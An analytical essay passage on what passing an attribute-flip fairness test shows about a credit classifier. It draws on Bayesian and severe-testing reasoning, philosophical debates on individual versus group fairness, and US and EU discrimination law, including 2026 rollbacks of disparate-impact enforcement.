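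## What passing an individual-fairness test is evidence of

When a lender reports that its classifier passed an attribute-flip test, a regulator has to decide how much the result should change her opinion of the classifier. A result supports one hypothesis over another only if the result is more likely if the first is true than if the second is. The philosopher Ian Hacking stated this principle, the law of likelihood, in 1965, according to *Error Probing Tools versus Logics of Evidence* (2019). The ratio of the two probabilities, called the likelihood ratio, measures how strong the support is.

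### A pass that changes nobody's estimate

Suppose the regulator knows that the classifier is group-blind and thinks there is a 30% chance that it fails the minority. To make this definite, say that a classifier fails the minority if its error rate is at least 20 points higher for the minority than for the majority. By Bayes' rule,

odds after a pass = odds before × P(pass | fails the minority) / P(pass | does not)

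The odds of harm before the test are 30 to 70. A group-blind classifier always passes, whether or not it causes harm, so the likelihood ratio is 1. The odds stay at 30 to 70, and the regulator should still think there is a 30% chance of harm.

Suppose instead that she counts errors in each group, and that this count misses the gap in 10% of the classifiers that fail the minority and wrongly finds one in 5% of the others.

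| | Attribute flip | Error count |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a pass if the classifier fails the minority | 100% | 10% |
| Chance of a pass if it does not | 100% | 95% |
| Estimate of harm after a pass | 30% | 4% |
| Estimate of harm after a failure | Cannot happen | 89% |

The error count can reassure her only because a different count could have worried her. The two possible estimates, 4% and 89%, average to the original 30% when weighted by how likely each result is, as they must for any test. A test with only one possible result therefore can't change the estimate.

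The calculation changes if the regulator doesn't know whether the classifier uses the group. A pass on every possible input then shows that the classifier is group-blind, and the effect on her estimate depends on whether group-blind classifiers are more or less likely than others to fail minorities. Suppose 40% of the classifiers that fail the minority are group-blind, compared with 60% of the rest. A pass then lowers her estimate of the probability that the classifier fails the minority from 30% to 22%. If the percentages are swapped, a pass raises it to 39%.

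Lenders who deliberately penalised the minority would produce the first pattern. The second pattern is plausible where the groups need different rules, as in the earlier example of an employer's decision tree, which passed the test only while it was wrong about 90% of the minority. The experiments on real models don't show which pattern is more common, so even here a pass is weak evidence about harm, and it's uncertain whether it indicates more harm or less.

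### Severe tests

Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, reaches the same conclusion without assigning the hypothesis a probability. In *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2022), she argues that data support a claim only if they come from a test that would probably have found any flaws in the claim. If the method was practically guaranteed to agree with the claim, she calls the result "bad evidence, no test". A test's *severity* is the probability that it would have found evidence against the claim if the claim were false. *Error Statistics versus Bayes Factor Tests* (2025) uses the same definition.

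One of Mayo's examples is a set of clinical trials at Duke University between 2007 and 2010, in which over 100 patients were promised cancer treatment tailored to them. The prediction model behind the trials seemed to do well in cross-validation, where researchers check a model on cases held back while building it. But a student had warned that the developers removed more than half of the original samples and kept only those that fitted the model best. When researchers at another cancer centre kept the training and test data apart, the model did no better than chance at predicting which treatment would work.

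The Duke developers' check was unlikely to expose a bad model because they had removed the cases that could expose it. An attribute-flip test has a similar weakness as a check on group harm, although nobody has tampered with the data. Exposing that harm requires people whose true outcomes are known, and the test doesn't use outcomes.

Severity depends on the claim as well as the test. Suppose a classifier passes on 100 random inputs:

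- **"Fewer than 5% of inputs are discriminatory instances."** If the share were 5%, the test would have found at least one with a probability of 99.4%, so this claim has passed a severe test.
- **"Fewer than 1% are."** If the share were 1%, the test would have found one with a probability of only 63%, which is much weaker support.
- **"The classifier doesn't fail the minority."** If the classifier is group-blind, the test had no chance of finding otherwise. The severity is zero.

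Mayo also distinguishes between how probable a claim is and how well it has been tested. Physicists thought the Higgs particle probably existed long before they came to regard its existence as well tested, in about 2012. Similarly, a regulator may have good reasons, such as audits of similar lenders, to believe that a lender serves its minority customers well. But she had those reasons before the flip test, and a pass doesn't add to them.

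### Too few inputs, or the wrong property

A program can pass a test and still have faults, either because the tester tried too few inputs or because the test doesn't measure the property that is faulty. The table compares a classifier that uses the group to decide 1% of inputs with the credit-record classifier, which never uses the group but is wrong about 58% of the minority.

| Random inputs tested | Chance that the classifier with 1% discriminatory instances passes | Chance that the credit-record classifier passes |
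|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 100% |
| 300 | 5% | 100% |
| 1,000 | Under 0.01% | 100% |

Testing more inputs solves the first problem. If the regulator thinks there is a 30% chance that 1% of inputs are discriminatory instances, and a 70% chance that none are, 300 passes should reduce her estimate from 30% to about 2%. A better search or an exhaustive proof would reduce it further.

None of this helps with the credit-record classifier. A lender that reports a million tests without a failure has excellent evidence that it treats identical files identically, but no more evidence about its errors than it had after one test. A reader who doesn't ask what the lender measured could easily mistake the large number for a sign of a thorough audit.

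### What the test does well

The attribute-flip test was designed to check whether a program treats otherwise identical people differently, so it would be unfair to judge it only by a harm it was not built to find. The test can be run without waiting years to see who repays. It can also find unequal treatment that group totals hide, as it did in the decision tree that Themis tested.

In *What's Individual about Individual Fairness?* (2025), Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues also defend tests that compare individuals. They imagine an applicant who is rejected by one university and later graduates with distinction from a similar one. This success suggests that the first university made a mistake, but they doubt that it proves unfairness. The applicant would have a more convincing complaint if a friend from the same school had got in with lower grades and test scores. On their view, a decision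 about one person can be right or wrong by itself, but it can be unfair only in comparison with how someone else fared.

One proposal is that a violation of individual fairness should always be provable by pointing to a small set of people. Under a similarity metric, two similar people who were treated differently are enough, and information about other applicants can't undo the proof. Group measures provide no such proof, because adding or removing one person can make equal selection rates unequal. For example, a woman can show that a bank's refusal was unfair if the bank would have approved the same file with "male" on it, but not just from knowing that the bank approves fewer women than men.

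Ben-David and colleagues add that the evidence should identify who was treated worse, which the original definition of individual fairness doesn't require. Suppose a bank approves one of 100 similar applicants. The other 99 can all complain, but the bank can satisfy the definition just by refusing the one it approved, which helps nobody.

Regulators could also use a test of this kind. *On Testing for Discrimination Using Causal Models* (Chockler and Halpern, 2022) describes a procedure in which a bank discloses its classifier's inputs and lets a regulator run it, but keeps the rest secret. The bank may ask the regulator to accept certain inputs that correlate with a sensitive attribute as "allowed" if it can show a business need for them. The paper's main example is salary. The classifier counts as fair if changing the sensitive attributes while the allowed inputs stay fixed never changes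 the decision for any applicant, not just on average.

Unlike a plain attribute flip, their procedure checks for proxies, which are inputs that can stand in for a sensitive attribute. Inputs that the regulator hasn't allowed must reveal nothing about the attribute beyond what the allowed inputs reveal. Such clues can be hard to spot. If equal shares of men and women own pets, knowing whether someone owns a pet doesn't by itself help predict their gender. But if pet ownership is correlated with salary among men and not among women, you can predict gender better from both than from salary alone.

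Under these rules, the credit-record classifier passes the proxy check if the regulator allows formal records as an input and fails if she doesn't. The minority makes up 1.7% of the people with a record in the training sample and 9.5% of those without one, so having a record reveals something about group membership. The bank could make a strong case for allowing records, since people with one repay far more often than people without one. But that comparison comes from a sample of mostly majority-group members, so the regulator should ask for repayment rates by group before she decides.

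### Discrimination or inaccuracy

Suppose the regulator discovers that the lender refuses three quarters of creditworthy minority applicants. Whether this is discrimination or only inaccuracy affects what the lender owes those applicants.

One argument for calling the lender's mistakes inaccuracy is that it applies the same rule to everyone and meant no harm. The mistakes also affect both groups. In the training sample, the rule would wrongly refuse 280 minority members, but also 760 majority members who lack a record and would have repaid. On Ben-David and colleagues' view, all 1,040 have suffered a mistake, and no minority member was treated worse than a majority applicant with the same file. Collecting better data would be a sensible response, as it would be for any other inaccurate program.

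But the mistakes fall very unevenly. The 280 are 70% of the minority members without a record, while the 760 are 20% of the majority members without one. The mix of mistakes also differs. For every bad risk it accepts, the lender turns away 1.3 good ones in the majority and 28 in the minority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument by Babic and Johnson King that fairness requires equal care for each group, and that a difference in this kind of ratio is initial evidence of unfairness. It also describes Hellman's view that such a difference is only suggestive, because the ratio depends partly on how many people in each group would repay.

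Lazar and Stone propose a standard that fits the lender's case more closely. They consider a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its users could improve it without unreasonably worsening predictions for an advantaged group. Whether the lender meets this standard depends on its alternatives. If its only alternative were to approve everyone, the lender could reasonably say that the loss of accuracy for the majority was too great. A different rule for each group would avoid that loss, but it may be illegal. Records of rent payments might provide much of the same benefit without using group membership. If the lender could buy them cheaply, its present rule would be unfair by this standard.

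The cause of the errors may also matter. Researchers traced part of one face-recognition program's poor results for women to its training on photographs of celebrities. Famous women tend to wear more make-up than other women, so the program had learned to treat make-up as a sign of being female. The encyclopedia leaves open whether this is an oversight or a consequence of unjust beauty standards, and whether such inaccuracies are unfair. The scale of the errors may matter too. Creel and Hellman argue that an arbitrary error by one bank is not a moral concern in itself, but can become one if every lender makes the same error and shuts the same people out of borrowing. Lenders that train on similar records could easily make the same error.

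"Inaccuracy" seems adequate when a lender had no practical way to discover the gap. It is much less adequate when the lender has measured the gap and has a reasonable alternative to the rule, because keeping the rule then means choosing to let the minority bear most of the harm from its mistakes. A lender that runs only attribute-flip tests is also responsible for not looking for the gap, particularly if it knows its training data contain few minority records.

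### Whether individual and group fairness compete

A lender may not have to choose between fairness to individuals and fairness to groups. Binns (2020), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, argues that the two rest on the same moral concerns. These include consistency, which means treating like cases alike, and egalitarianism, the idea that people shouldn't be worse off because of circumstances beyond their control. Researchers tend to associate consistency with individual fairness and egalitarianism with group fairness, but Binns thinks either kind of measure can express either concern.

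Binns gives the example of a college that compares applicants' admissions test scores. If the college believes that hardship lowers one group's scores by an average of 100 points, it can require equal admission rates, which is a group measure, or use an individual measure that treats a score of 1500 from that group as similar to a score of 1600 from the other. If it believes instead that the difference in scores reflects personal choices, it can compare the raw scores or require equal calibration, so that its predictions are equally reliable for both groups. Binns says the real disagreement is about what caused the difference.

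Binns also argues that a model still generalises about groups, although smaller ones, because it gives the same prediction to everyone with the same features, based on what happened to earlier people with those features. This is his answer to those who prefer individual fairness because it seems to judge people as individuals.

Binns's argument is persuasive about principles, but the credit example shows that the measures he pairs can give opposite results in practice. If the lender believes that differences in repayment are entirely a matter of personal choice, Binns would let it either compare raw features or require equal calibration. The record-only rule passes the raw-feature comparison because people with the same record get the same decision, but the estimates behind it fail equal calibration. They give everyone without a record a 25% chance of repaying, when the true figure is 20%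 for the majority and 70% for the minority.

This conflict comes from a factual question about whether a missing record means the same thing in both groups, rather than from rival views about justice. Only the calibration check uses the outcomes that could answer that question. Binns's framework allows a correction, since he would count an applicant who took an exam in a second language as better qualified than a native speaker with the same score. But the lender could make such a correction only after learning that its files need one.

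### Whether anyone can change only race or sex

The attribute-flip test has the same design as an audit study, where researchers send matched applications that differ only in a sign of race or sex. For example, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers made-up résumés under names such as Emily, Greg, Lakisha and Jamal, and compared callback rates. According to *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025), many people consider such studies the gold standard for detecting discrimination.

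Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that this approach misunderstands race. Her title refers to a television sketch in which the comedian Eddie Murphy puts on white make-up to see how people in New York treat him as a white man. Like an audit study, the sketch changes the signs of race and keeps everything else about the person the same. Kohler-Hausmann accepts that researchers can do this but objects to what they conclude from it.

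She starts from the constructivist view that racial categories come from a history of slavery, colonisation, segregation and immigration law, not from biology. If so, race affects what a person's other characteristics mean, and it is a mistake to speak of two people who are identical apart from race. An experiment that changes only a name or a skin colour reduces race to its outward signs. She concludes that measuring a causal effect is not enough to identify discrimination, which also requires an account of what the racial categories are and a moral theory of fairness.

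Phenomenal World's *Disparate Causes, pt. I* (2019) supports her by considering which names researchers compare. If discrimination were only an irrational reaction to an irrelevant label, researchers would have as much reason to compare Katies with Claires as Gregs with Jamals. They choose Greg and Jamal because of the history and social meaning attached to those names.

The credit example illustrates Kohler-Hausmann's point numerically. When a tester changes "minority" to "majority" on the file of someone without a formal record, the rest of the file stays the same, but its meaning changes, because the chance of repayment associated with it drops from 70% to 20%.

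The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that the philosopher Weinberger has defended the causal approach by arguing that researchers can study the effect of the signals of race or sex, rather than of race or sex themselves. This defence gives good support to conclusions drawn from a failed flip test. If changing the group on a file changes the decision, the program is responding to that entry, whatever race turns out to be. The defence gives less support to conclusions drawn from a passed test. The encyclopedia describes an argument by Hu and Kohler-Hausmann that an algorithm favouring mathematics graduates isn't truly unaware of sex in a society that steers men towards mathematics and women away from it. If banks have steered the minority away from formal credit, one could say the same of a classifier that relies on credit records.

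However, the objection is not a reason to prefer group measures. Its strong form applies to any measure that defines race or sex by a label in the data, including error rates by group. Its more modest form is that testers should state and defend what they mean by race or sex, which they can do with either kind of test.

### Where the law draws the line

American law distinguishes *disparate treatment*, treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, from *disparate impact*, using a neutral practice that has worse effects on one group without sufficient justification. The attribute-flip test resembles a common test for disparate treatment. In one employment case quoted by Phenomenal World, the court asked whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race and all else had been equal. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What is perceived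 when race is perceived and why it matters*, note that some Supreme Court Justices also define disparate treatment as an outcome caused by race.

According to Phenomenal World, a disparate-impact case usually has three stages. The plaintiff shows that a practice disproportionately affects a minority. The company then argues that the practice serves a legitimate business purpose. Finally, the plaintiff can propose an alternative that serves the same purpose with less effect on the minority. A minority applicant could begin a case against the lender by citing its approval rates of 60% and 20%. The lender would reply that formal records predict repayment, and the applicant could propose adding rent payments. Passing a flip test would not rebut this claim. But the applicant would have little evidence of a disproportionate effect against the employer that hires only finance graduates, because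 that employer hires the same share of both groups despite its errors.

Several federal agencies limited or ended their use of disparate impact in 2026. In June, the Transportation Department announced that it was rescinding part of its disparate impact regulations (Claims Journal, *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation*, 2026). In July, the Education Department decided to treat school policies that disproportionately harm one group as discriminatory only if the discrimination is intentional (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). In August, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, also stopped bringing disparate impact cases (Berry, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, 2026).

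Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports that the commission argued that cases without discriminatory intent exceed its authority and in effect require companies to make decisions based on race. The credit example partly supports the second argument because its most accurate rule uses group membership, although rent records might make that unnecessary.

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw decades-old guidelines that help employers avoid unintentional discrimination in hiring, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The change that matters most to lenders is the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's rollback of long-standing protections against lending discrimination. A civil rights group has sued to overturn the rollback, the second such lawsuit according to Law360's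 *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

Workers can still bring disparate-impact claims themselves when an agency stops enforcing the law, because Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII, the main federal law on employment discrimination, in 1991. The legal position of people refused loans is less certain while the lawsuits continue. Meanwhile, American companies face less legal pressure to look for gaps between groups, and an attribute-flip test still addresses the kind of discrimination that federal agencies say they will pursue.

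The European Union's Race Equality Directive of 2000 similarly distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. It prohibits both and covers services offered to the public as well as employment. Direct discrimination means treating one person less favourably than another in a comparable situation because of racial or ethnic origin. The comparison can be with how the other person *would* be treated, so the result of an attribute flip is relevant. Indirect discrimination requires no intent. It occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts people of one origin at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. A lender that passed every flip test would therefore still have to justify relying on formal records, which would be hard if rent payments predicted repayment just as well.
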